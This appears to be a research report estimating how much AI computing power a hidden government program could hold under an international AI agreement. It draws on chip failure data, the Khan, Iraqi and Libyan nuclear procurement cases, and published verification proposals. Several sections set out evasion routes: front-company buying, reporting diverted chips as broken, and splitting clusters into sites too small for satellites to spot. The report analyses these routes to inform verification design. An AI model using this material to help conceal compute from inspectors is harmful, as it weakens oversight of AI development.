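At the best current failure rate of about 4% a year, a cluster with no repairs would still have four-fifths of its chips working after five years. At 9%, the rate from the Llama 3 run, it would have more than three-fifths. Breakage at 4% a year would take 17 years to halve the number of working chips, while a stockpile's share of the world's computing power currently halves about every nine months.

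The model uses a constant failure rate, but the real rate could rise or fall. Chips may fail more often as they age. If the rate started at 4% and rose by two percentage points a year, 66% would survive five years without repair instead of 82%. The rate could also fall, because failures cluster in a few bad machines. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. On Delta, most of the serious memory errors appeared during initial testing. A program that tests its chips hard while it can still buy more would therefore start with a more reliable set.

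Repaired chips may also be less reliable than chips that never failed. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese phone maker vivo, says that machines with past failures were more likely to fail again even after repair, and that the company excluded them from large training runs. The half-repaired columns are therefore somewhat optimistic.

The model counts individual chips, but engineers running large training jobs need H100 servers with all eight chips working. If 82% of chips survive and nobody moves them between machines, only about 20% of servers will still have all eight. H100s in these servers sit on removable modules, so technicians can take working modules from some servers to complete others and use nearly all the surviving chips. This is much harder when connectors are loose or boards are damaged, and moving modules without breaking them takes practice.

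### Iran's F-14s

Equipment that has run for decades under sanctions offers a rough check. Iran had received 79 American F-14 fighters by its 1979 revolution, after which the United States cut off spare parts. The F-14s are a better test than Iran's airliners because Iranian airlines have kept acquiring second-hand aircraft through intermediaries, while nobody could sell Iran another F-14.

Outside estimates in the 2010s put the number still in service at about 40, down from 79 some 35 years earlier, which is a loss of about 2% a year. If only 20 could fly, which is within the range of the estimates, the loss was about 4% a year. Both figures include aircraft lost in the war with Iraq. Only the starting and finishing numbers are reasonably clear, so we can't tell whether the losses came at a steady rate.

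Iran's F-14 fleet shows how much repair can do. A fighter develops many faults a year that would ground it without a new part, so Iranian technicians must have fixed nearly all of them. They took parts from other aircraft, copied some in Iran and smuggled in others. The US Navy also flew the F-14 until 2006, which kept parts in circulation. The Pentagon stopped selling leftover parts in 2007 for fear that they would reach Iran.

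Accelerators would be harder to maintain in this way. An aircraft is made of thousands of replaceable parts, many of which a good machine shop can copy, but most of an accelerator's value is in one sealed package that only a few companies can make. The aircraft also flew only some of the time, while a program would want its chips to run continuously. A program therefore probably couldn't repair accelerators at the rate Iran repaired its aircraft, but accelerators develop serious faults less often, so annual losses are similar for both.

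Parts smuggling would depend, as it did for Iran, on others still using the same equipment. While data centres elsewhere run millions of H100s, spare boards and modules will reach the second-hand market. V100s that cost $10,000 new sold for about $60 in March 2026, according to Cao and colleagues. An international agreement that collected old chips would remove this supply just when a hidden program needed it.

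### Spares, restarts and slower chips

An owner also loses the use of some working chips, because operators hold spares so that a failure doesn't leave thousands of chips waiting. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve, Cao and colleagues set aside 10% extra accelerators, and Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5% to 20%. A program that can't restock must take its spares from the chips it already has. At a 4% annual failure rate with no repair, a 5% reserve lasts about 15 months.

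Restarting from a saved copy of the model also takes time, partly because the servers have to reconnect. On 32,000 accelerators, 95% to 97% of Meta's time was still productive. On 100,000, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, which would leave only 44% of the time productive. Meta built a system that lets most of the cluster continue while one part recovers, and expects it to raise the figure to 80%. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that saving and reloading the model would not overwhelm training until a cluster reached about 70 million accelerators. That estimate assumes very fast storage and covers the time spent saving and reloading, whereas much of the delay at Meta came from reconnecting servers and the slow first step after a restart.

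A smaller program has fewer interruptions, but its skill at recovering from them matters more than its size. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would be interrupted about every eight hours. With ten-minute recoveries, it would lose 2% of its time. Lablup's team, though, had a median downtime of 1.9 hours when software retried automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand. At those speeds, the cluster would lose 19% and 28% of its time.

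These figures improve with experience. *SIGMA* (2025), which covers training on a newly introduced accelerator, reports that the share of chips available for work rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last as the operators automated fault handling. Published research also helps. Kim and colleagues' method keeps a working copy of the model on the chips that survive a failure, which made recovery 3.6 to 6.5 times faster on clusters of up to 72 A100s. They plan to release the software.

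Together, these losses are larger than the loss from dead chips alone. A program that started with 10,000 H100s, lost 4% of them a year and repaired half of the failures would have about 9,000 after five years. Keeping 5% as spares would leave about 8,600 in use. If each recovery took 1.9 hours, those chips would produce as much as about 7,000 running without interruption.

A program could also run its chips more slowly to make them last longer. In the simplest model, a processor's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10% cuts its power use and heat by about 27%. But at a 4% failure rate, breakage destroys only about 10% of the computing the chips could otherwise do over five years, so a 10% slowdown would not increase total computing even if it prevented every failure. At a 9% failure rate, breakage destroys about 20%, and the slowdown would increase total computing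 if it cut failures by more than half. Running slower makes more sense for a program that plans to last ten years or more, or that wants to use less electricity and give off less heat for other reasons.

### Repair and secrecy

A hidden program would have trouble using China's repair trade as ordinary companies do, because sending 200 dead H100s a year to a workshop in Shenzhen would give outsiders the chips' serial numbers and a good idea of the cluster's size. The program would have to train its own technicians or hire people with experience repairing these chips, of whom there are probably only a few hundred. Buying replacements would create the same risk of exposure as buying the original chips. Most hidden programs would therefore do better to buy extra chips at the start and accept the losses.

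Owners could also hide diverted chips by reporting them as broken. Because the true failure rate is uncertain by a factor of several, an owner of 100,000 declared accelerators could report that 9% had failed in a year when only 1% had, and move the other 8,000 to a secret site. Belfield's proposed registry could prevent this if inspectors required the owner to hand in every dead chip and checked that its serial number matched and that it no longer worked.

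## What do secret nuclear purchasing networks show?

The Chinese buyers behind most of the evidence so far hid their purchases but not their AI work, whereas Iraq, Iran and Libya had to hide both their purchases and the nuclear work they were buying for. All three had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreeing to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. They then secretly bought equipment that could make the material for a bomb. Pakistan, home of the main supplier to Iran and Libya, never signed the treaty, so its position was closer to that of a barred buyer.

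The equipment was the gas centrifuge. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the light isotope that a bomb needs. A centrifuge spins gaseous uranium so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in the light ones. One machine separates very little, so a plant links hundreds of them into a cascade. The hardest part to make is the rotor, the thin-walled tube that spins.

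### From Pakistan's buyer to Iran's supplier

A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's secret uranium enrichment project, started with a list of suppliers. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) reports that in 1979 the Washington Post named him as an engineer who had left the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo four years earlier with "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints". He bought much of what the project needed abroad. The purchases continued after the newspaper story, and the project went on to make weapons-grade uranium.

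*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) describes how Khan and his associates turned this import business into an export business as well. Christopher Clary's master's thesis, summarised in FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, also traces the sales to Pakistan's purchasing operation of the 1970s and 1980s.

Iran became the network's first major customer in 1987. In the mid-1990s it received 500 P-1 centrifuges, Pakistan's first mass-deployed model, some of them retired from Pakistan's own program. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that this many could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. They think that without the network, Iran probably could not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges. By the early 1990s, Western intelligence agencies suspected that Iran was getting Pakistani help, but they did little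 about it.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly named a secret site at Natanz. Inspectors who visited the next February found a pilot plant and underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran announced its first enrichment in a full cascade in April 2006, 19 years after it first received foreign help, though it had suspended the work for part of that time.

Much less is known about North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein say the evidence strongly suggests that the network supplied centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers. North Korea denied having a centrifuge program, then showed centrifuges to visiting American scientists in 2010.

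Khan also offered his services to Iraq in late 1990. Iraqi officials suspected a trap, because Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample first. They later told inspectors that nothing had arrived. The people running a hidden AI program would also worry that any broker who offered them chips was setting a trap.

### Iraq's experts and machine tools

Iraq had found other help by then. Its centrifuge program began in 1987 with a decades-old, unclassified American design, and within a year was struggling to make the parts. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study based on German court proceedings and interviews with participants, describes how a half-Iraqi-owned German company, H+H Metalform, introduced Iraq to two specialists. Walter Busse had retired from MAN, a firm that developed centrifuges for the European enrichment company Urenco. Bruno Stemmler still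 worked there and felt underpaid. In August 1988 Stemmler flew to Baghdad with a 20-to-30-centimetre stack of centrifuge documents, many of them classified.

Iraqi officials then had to choose between buying parts for a prototype and buying the machines to make centrifuges in quantity. Machines bought early would be wasted if the design changed, but waiting would give foreign intelligence agencies longer to notice and interfere. In late 1988 they decided to buy the machines, although they were far from having a tested prototype.

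Iraq planned a factory, Al Furat, to build 1,000 centrifuges a year and later 4,000, partly because it expected to reject many parts. About 1,500 machines of the early design would have made enough uranium for one weapon a year. Iraq ordered a tube-forming machine for 6.3 million Deutschmarks and clean-room buildings for about 25 million marks and £10 million. The builders of one clean room thought it was for making tubes.

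H+H also arranged purchases from other firms. Its co-owner, Dietrich Hinze, telephoned companies on Iraq's behalf, and although many refused to meet the Iraqis, he always found one that would. For the bottom bearing, Iraq bought about 1,000 sets of tiny balls and pins made for dental drills, because Stemmler had said their makers were unlikely to be suspicious.

H+H agreed to make about 50 rotors for the prototype but could not meet the specifications. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, this failure gave an opening to Karl-Heinz Schaab, another former MAN specialist, and Iraq became interested in carbon-fibre rotors.

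The case study argues that, without the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq would probably have been making enough uranium for several weapons a year by the mid-1990s. That forecast depends on the factory at Al Furat, which was well behind schedule and had no centrifuges in its main assembly building when the Gulf War began in 1991. The plan Iraq gave to inspectors, described in a 1991 United Nations document, was slower, with a 100-machine cascade in 1993 and a 500-machine one in 1996. The plan may understate Iraq's ambitions, because Iraq was still hiding much of the program when it handed the plan over.

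Inspectors learned most of this after the war. According to an IAEA account, the press had speculated for years before the inspections, but there was no hard information. The first inspection began on 15 May 1991, and Iraq kept concealing centrifuge work even after it became more open about its suppliers in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Outsiders did not grasp the full importance of Rashdiya, the main research site, until Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the program, defected in 1995. When reporters and German officials asked Stemmler in 1990 where the site was, he put it on the wrong side of Baghdad because his drivers had taken a roundabout route.

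### What Libya bought and what worked

Libya is the clearest case of the gap between buying equipment and using it, because it gave up its program in December 2003 and opened its stores to inspectors. The table combines the IAEA's 2004 and 2008 reports, both titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. The P-2 is Pakistan's second, faster centrifuge, with a rotor of very strong steel.

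| What Libya sought | What arrived | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines in 1997, and most parts for 200 more, without rotors or magnets | Tests of single machines; no complete cascade |
| 10,000 P-2 centrifuges | Two test machines in 2000, then many parts from December 2002, but no rotors | Nothing; the parts were still in unopened boxes |
| A plant to process uranium ore | Modules from 1986, without instructions or the section that makes the gas | Never operated with uranium |
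| 20 tonnes of uranium gas | About 2 tonnes | Never used in a centrifuge, according to Libya |

Libya told the agency that it had first successfully tested a single P-1 centrifuge by October 2000, more than three years after delivery. The earlier report mentions only two successful high-speed tests, both in 2002. Foreign experts trained Libyans in welding, gas handling and computer-controlled machining, but gave them no practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge.

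Some of the equipment was also old or incomplete. At least one casing had been used in Pakistan until 1987, and a South African company, Tradefin, had tried and failed to make the steel rotors for the P-2. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans "didn't seem very competent at this". Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the full plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Libya could have done so only if someone had solved the rotor problem, and the records contain no evidence that anyone had.

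Albright and Hinderstein estimate that each centrifuge has about a hundred different components, so Libya's order of 10,000 came to roughly a million parts. The IAEA lists 13 countries through which the network obtained or shipped equipment. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made about 15% of the components, and its owners seemed not to know what the parts were for. Workshops sent their output to Dubai under false certificates, and the network repacked it there for Libya. Libya was also moving towards buying tools, as Iraq had. In 2001 it bought its own precision workshop so that it could replace broken centrifuges or add to the 10,000.

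American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the CIA got inside the Malaysian company, which led to the seizure of centrifuge parts on a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in October 2003. But the authorities missed parts from Turkey on the same ship, and a container of P-2 components reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya renounced the program.

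### How long secrecy lasted

The time from first foreign help to exposure varied from about 4 to 15 years.

| Program | First foreign help | Exposure | Years | Position when exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975, Khan's lists | 1979, press reports | 4 | Purchases continued |
| Iraq | about 1987 | 1991, inspections after a war | 4 | Prototype work, no cascade |
| Iran | 1987 | 2002, opposition group | 15 | Pilot plant under construction |
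| Libya | 1991, first drawings and parts from Khan | 2003, seized ship | nearly 13 | Single machines tested |

Libya's date is debatable because Khan first offered to sell the country centrifuges in 1984, and another foreign expert had been helping it since the early 1980s. Iraq's four years would have been longer without the war, and the total is eight if one counts until Kamel's defection.

These intervals suggest that a hidden AI program would be hard to catch early. Even four years of secrecy would be long enough for 10,000 H100s to finish a run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations. The sample also leaves out any program that nobody has exposed. But inspectors in that period mostly checked the sites and material that governments declared, and an AI agreement could give its inspectors wider powers from the start.

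Being named in the press also did not stop Khan, who kept trading for about 25 more years, until Pakistan detained him in 2004. Albright and Hinderstein blame this partly on Pakistani governments that denied everything and partly on the United States, which often put other aims ahead of stopping him.

Suppliers or the buyer's enemies can also sabotage purchased equipment. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, altered the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 machines. AI accelerators are open to similar sabotage because their owners cannot read or replace the maker's firmware. A chip altered to return occasional wrong results would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary faulty one. There is no public record of anyone selling sabotaged accelerators to a Chinese buyer, but a hidden program buying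 from strangers would have to test for sabotage.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Buyers for a centrifuge plant had to give false explanations for its parts, because a complete centrifuge has essentially one use. AI accelerators are ordinary commercial products, so a buyer has to hide only its identity. The accelerator market is also far larger. Ten thousand H100s would be about 0.05% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so the order would be much easier to hide among lawful sales than an order for 10,000 centrifuges.

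Turning purchases into working machines is also much easier with chips. Ten thousand H100s arrive as 1,250 finished servers rather than a million components, and a competent technician can start each server soon after delivery. Large clusters need skilled operators, but a badly run cluster loses only part of its output, whereas Libya got no enriched uranium from its purchases. Much of what kept Libya from a bomb would therefore not hold back a program that bought complete servers.

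Chips are easier to control than centrifuges when it comes to manufacturing. Khan's network could teach a workshop in Malaysia or Turkey to make most centrifuge parts, though not the rotors, but no workshop could make an H100's processor or HBM. Switching from buying finished goods to buying the tools to make them is therefore harder for chips. The three Iraqi contracts priced above came to roughly $33 million at 1989 exchange rates, while Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024 alone and still depended on foreign memory. A state without a chip industry could not repeat Iraq's plan with AI chips.

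Nuclear work leaves physical evidence that computing does not. Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on Libya's centrifuges and in its test area. In 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA some centrifuge parts to sample, and the results supported Libya's claim that the contamination had come with the foreign equipment. A data centre's high electricity use partly makes up for the lack of residue, because it makes the site easier to detect. A centrifuge plant that makes one weapon's worth of uranium a year can run on well under a megawatt, while a data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about ten. Serial numbers can also help trace chips, but only if someone recorded them.

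AI chips lose relative value faster than centrifuges, at least today. Pakistan's retired P-1 centrifuges were still useful to Iran because a bomb takes the same amount of uranium whatever other countries own. An old H100 would hold its value more like an old centrifuge only if an agreement stopped the production of new chips.

The ease of copying electronic files is likely to matter more for AI than it did for uranium. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic and therefore easy to copy, and Libya handed over full sets of centrifuge drawings on two compact discs. When Libya said it had received no weapon designs electronically, the agency wrote that it was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove this. A trained AI model is itself a file, so inspectors who found and closed a secret data centre could not be sure they had found every copy of the models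 trained there.

### What AI verification researchers take from the record

Several researchers have used nuclear inspections as a model for checking compliance with an AI agreement. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods, five of which need no permission from the suspected country: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. As a nuclear precedent for satellite images, they cite the IAEA, which uses them to check governments' statements and plan inspections. They accept that each method has gaps and suggest combining several so that one covers another's weaknesses.

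They also list ways to evade each one, and the nuclear cases include examples of most. They expect a government to evade customs checks by making chips at home or using older ones, to evade financial checks by using shell companies, and to guard against whistleblowers with secrecy and a small staff. Libya's case shows how well secrecy can work. In 1986, engineers at a design company drew up plans for four nuclear facilities for a client they could not identify. They knew the work was secret and the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but little else they could have reported.

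People who know more may still keep quiet. In September 1988 Stemmler asked a long-standing colleague at MAN for centrifuge documents and told him Iraq or Iran wanted the parts. The colleague refused, tried to talk him out of it, and suggested they forget the meeting. His account came out years later at Hinze's trial. A reward or a safe way to report might have persuaded him to speak up, which is why Wasil and colleagues want governments to offer both.

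*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite images a smaller role, ranking them among "less robust" supplements to six main layers of checks. Three layers rely on technology in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper argues that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, but concedes that the effectiveness of the layers based on people is unclear and that much of the technology does not exist yet.

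The nuclear record gives little reason to think that intelligence or interviews would be enough on their own. American intelligence had people inside Khan's network and still missed cargo on the ship it had chosen to stop. Libya cooperated after 2003, but the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya's contact with the network began about ten years earlier than it had first admitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in early 2007 from members of the network. On many points, the agency could conclude only that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it reserves for when it lacks enough information to confirm a statement.

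Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, a nuclear practice that the cases support. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was inside a site they were barred from, though this would not help them find sites they did not know about.

Other proposals, including those of Belfield and of Scher and Thiergart, put more weight on tracking the chips themselves. The nearest nuclear equivalent is uranium accounting. The IAEA verified that Libya had not diverted any of its declared nuclear material, but the gas for the centrifuges had come through Khan's network, outside the accounts. A chip registry would likewise omit accelerators that its first inventory missed or that a factory never reported.

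Albright and Hinderstein proposed that governments tell the IAEA about both the nuclear sales they approve and those they refuse, and also report on equipment that has civilian as well as nuclear uses. In 2005 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of countries that control nuclear exports, told one another about refused sales but not approved ones, and did not routinely tell the IAEA about either. The equivalent for chips would be for sellers to pool records of refusals as well as sales, so that a buyer who tried one supplier after another, as Hinze did, would show up in them.

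Such reporting depends on countries enforcing their own rules. South Africa and Turkey belonged to the Suppliers Group, so companies there could import from other members with almost no checks on how they would use the goods. Some of those companies then made parts for Libya. An AI agreement that waived checks between its members would give smugglers the same reason to set up in whichever member enforced it least.

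## How much computing power could a hidden program hold at most?

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors track every new accelerator from the factory onwards, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement begins. A hidden program could then hold at most the chips that this search could miss, minus any that later break or are found. Nobody has measured this maximum, because no such agreement exists, but two groups published estimates in July 2026.

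### The published estimates

The more detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree around 2030 to control AI chips jointly, and they delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Each government tracks chips leaving the factories and moves nearly all existing ones into data centres that the other side can inspect.

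In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan well. American officials might still strongly suspect such a program without being able to prove it exists.

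In one branch of the scenario, the hidden program has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. The world figure looks reasonable. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the same group, projected 100 million H100e by December 2027 and growth of 2.25 times a year. It put the total at about 18 million at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI counted.

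For a total of 200 million H100e, the 80% interval is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Before allowing for the chance of detection, the group's median was about 1.5 million, three times the amount in the scenario.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary of the scenario he helped write, the blogger Scott Alexander says the two governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. The 1.5% is almost exactly the top of the group's interval, so it is better read as a bad case than a best guess. A reader's comment quotes the plan as claiming 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the computing power was verified. The remaining 0.1% matches the bottom of the interval, and the claim may refer to a later stage, after more checks.

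Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, but that does not follow from finding 98.5% of the world's chips. China held roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If its share was the same when the agreement began, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding about 14% of China's computing power.

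Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster by counting the accelerators that investigators couldn't trace. Of the 20.2 million accelerators in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. (The paper calls them chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100 equivalents.) Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers holds 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave around a million.

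A million chips is about 5% of the total, more than three times the top of AI Futures Project's range, but the two figures measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten count chips whose owners are missing from public data, and most of those owners are presumably ordinary companies with nothing to hide. AI Futures Project estimates the share one government could take while another was looking for it.

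The million is not a strict limit either. Knowing a chip's owner does not show where the chip is, and Epoch AI has identified the sites that hold only about 15% of the total. A government could also divert chips from companies that appear in the data, or from a factory that never reported making them.

### What a site looks like from outside

Whether outsiders can spot a site that houses the program's chips depends largely on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten examine the signs that could reveal sites of several sizes, assuming that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 megawatts.

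| H100e at one site | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide of at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

At 10,000 H100e, the cooling makes the site conspicuous. The computers fit in about 2,000 square metres, while cooling towers usually serve much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A small building with a row of cooling towers is therefore unusual enough to investigate. A whole installation of 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container.

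The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts comes from one open-source image classifier by Joshua Clymer. It recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten say a better-funded search might find smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses and many factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of them drawing up to 500 megawatts. A government could hide a large cluster behind such a business, though inspectors would have a short list of places to visit.

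These thresholds apply when nobody is trying to hide the site. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the race to superintelligence, expect a cheating government to use 5,000-chip sites. Each would draw about 5 megawatts, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably.

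The type of chip changes how much computing power fits under that limit. Huawei's CloudMatrix system needs about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e, so 10 megawatts would run about 5,000 H100e of Ascend chips, not counting power for cooling. A program that used Chinese chips to avoid foreign sellers would need about twice as many sites for the same computing power.

### A combined estimate

The figures for China allow a rough calculation that separates the ways a program could get chips from the ways it could lose them, which neither published estimate does. Suppose that the Chinese government spends one year, similar to 2026, gathering chips before an agreement. It buys some through front companies, takes some from its factories without recording them, and removes some from data centres already in the country by reporting them as broken or resold.

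| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought through front companies (H100e) | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Unreported factory output (H100e) | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Taken from existing data centres (H100e) | 20,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Total obtained (H100e) | 50,000 | 150,000 | 460,000 |
| Share that arrives | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share that works in a cluster | 70% | 85% | 95% |
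| Share in use after three years | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Working computing power (H100e) | 20,000 | 100,000 | 370,000 |

The front-company figures are about 4%, 10% and 40% of a year's smuggling at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025. The factory figures are about 1%, 5% and 11% of Huawei's projected output for 2026. The existing data centres would lose 1%, 3% or 8% of roughly 2 million H100e. All these shares are judgements.

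Some of the loss estimates rest on better evidence. In the Hao Global case, agents seized nearly as many chips as reached China. If that happened to the purchased chips in the low case, about 80% of the whole collection would still arrive. The share in use after three years is based on annual failure rates of 9%, 4% and 1%, no repairs, and 5% of the surviving chips held as spares. The share that works in a cluster is a guess at how many chips would be unusable because of mismatched generations, incomplete servers and missing links.

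The middle result, 100,000 H100e, is about 0.2% of the world's stock if that stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, to 50 million. The low and high results are 0.04% and 0.7%. The middle share is close to the 0.25% in AI Futures Project's scenario, where the hidden program has five times as many chips but starts when the world has four times as much computing power. The low and high columns combine every unlucky or lucky value at once, so the likely range is narrower.

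Changing one input at a time shows where the uncertainty lies.

| Input moved from low to high, others at the middle | Resulting H100e |
|---|---|
| Bought through front companies | 78,000 to 195,000 |
| Taken from existing data centres | 72,000 to 163,000 |
| Unreported factory output | 78,000 to 137,000 |
| Share that works in a cluster | 80,000 to 109,000 |
| Share in use after three years | 80,000 to 103,000 |
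| Share that arrives | 87,000 to 103,000 |

Front-company purchases affect the result most, and they are also the route most likely to end in an indictment. Without them, a program would have about 65,000 H100e in the middle case. Giving up a third of its chips might be worthwhile for a government that cared more about secrecy than speed.

Breakage matters much less. Even at a 9% annual failure rate with no repair, the program would keep about 80,000 H100e after three years.

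### How many sites can stay hidden

The table above assumes that nobody finds the program once it is running. In sites of 5,000 H100e, the middle estimate would need 20 buildings. If each has the same independent chance p of discovery in a year, then

chance that N sites all stay hidden for T years = (1 − p)^(N × T)

The next table gives the largest number of sites that would have at least an even chance of staying secret for three years.

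| Chance of finding each site in a year | Most sites | H100e at 5,000 per site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46 | 230,000 |
| 1% | 22 | 110,000 |
| 2% | 11 | 55,000 |
| 5% | 4 | 20,000 |

If p is around 1%, the program could hide roughly enough sites for the chips it could get in the middle case. If p is lower, the program runs out of chips first, but if it is higher, the risk of discovery sets the ceiling, which falls roughly in proportion as p rises. More chips could therefore raise the estimate most, and better detection could lower it most. Nobody has measured p for small data centres.

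The nuclear cases give only a weak check on the discovery rate, because they leave out undiscovered programs and inspectors of AI programs could have stronger powers. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya kept their programs out of public view for a combined 36 years, so outsiders exposed one program for every nine years of secrecy, or about 11% a year. If a hidden AI program had twenty sites, each with a 1% chance of discovery a year, the chance that at least one was found would be 18% a year, somewhat higher than the nuclear rate.

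The model's weakest assumption is that each site's risk of discovery is independent. The sites would share a chip supplier, a network and a few managers, so one defector could expose them all. But inspectors who found a single site might take it for a small illegal operation and stop looking. In either case, the risk would not grow with the number of sites in the way the formula implies.

### What the computing power would be worth

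At 35% utilisation, 500,000 H100e would complete about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days:

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^27

That is nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest published estimate for a model released in 2025. The middle case's 100,000 H100e would need about six months to match Grok 4's training compute. A single site of 5,000 H100s could match that of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a little over four months.

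The hidden program would have much less computing power than lawful developers. In AI Futures Project's scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development. That half is 200 times the hidden program's total, so the program would need about 17 years to do as much computing as everyone else's researchers do in a month. The group attributes its hidden program's slow progress to this gap. Alexander estimates that the program would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.

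But the hidden program would not have to repeat all that work. Under the plan, companies must publish their research methods, and a secret project could read them. The group therefore wants AI to improve mainly through added computing power, which a hidden program can't copy, and wants tight limits on better algorithms.

An agreement that halted AI development would make the same chips more valuable. One of the group's members wrote in the discussion of the scenario that 100,000 hidden accelerators would give little strategic advantage under the group's plan but might give more during a long shutdown, when nobody else was advancing.

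How much the ceiling matters also depends on the limit an agreement sets on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban runs above a fixed number of operations. The table converts those limits into H100s at 35% utilisation.

| Limit on one training run | H100s to reach it in 90 days | H100s to reach it in a year | Power for the year-long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | about 370 | about 90 | 0.1 MW |
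| 10^25 operations | about 3,700 | about 900 | 0.9 MW |
| 10^27 operations (two proposals) | about 370,000 | about 91,000 | 91 MW |

The strictest limit comes from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. Given a year, a program could exceed it using chips housed in a shipping container, which satellites would not pick out. The proposal would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, so it relies far more on tracking chips than on finding buildings. Only a program near or above the middle estimate could exceed the loosest limit within a year.

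### Electricity and the cost of scattering the chips

By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule, 500,000 H100s would draw about 500 megawatts, half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Huawei's CloudMatrix systems would draw nearly 1,000 megawatts to provide the same computing power. If each site held 5,000 H100s, the program would need 100 sites. It would have at least an even chance of keeping them all secret for three years only if each site's yearly chance of discovery were below about one in 430. A program of that size would probably need a few large sites with a convincing cover instead, and large sites are the easiest to spot by satellite.

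Scattering the chips would have little effect on small experiments or on running a finished model, but it would slow down large training runs. For a trillion-parameter model, each exchange of corrections between sites takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and under 3 minutes at 100. If the sites worked alone for an hour between exchanges and stopped computing while they sent the data, they would be idle about 31% of the time on the slower link and about 4% on the faster one. Training also becomes less efficient when the sites' copies of the model diverge for an hour. A combined loss of 30% would cut the 90-day total for 500,000 H100e from 1.4 × 10^27 operations to less than 10^27.

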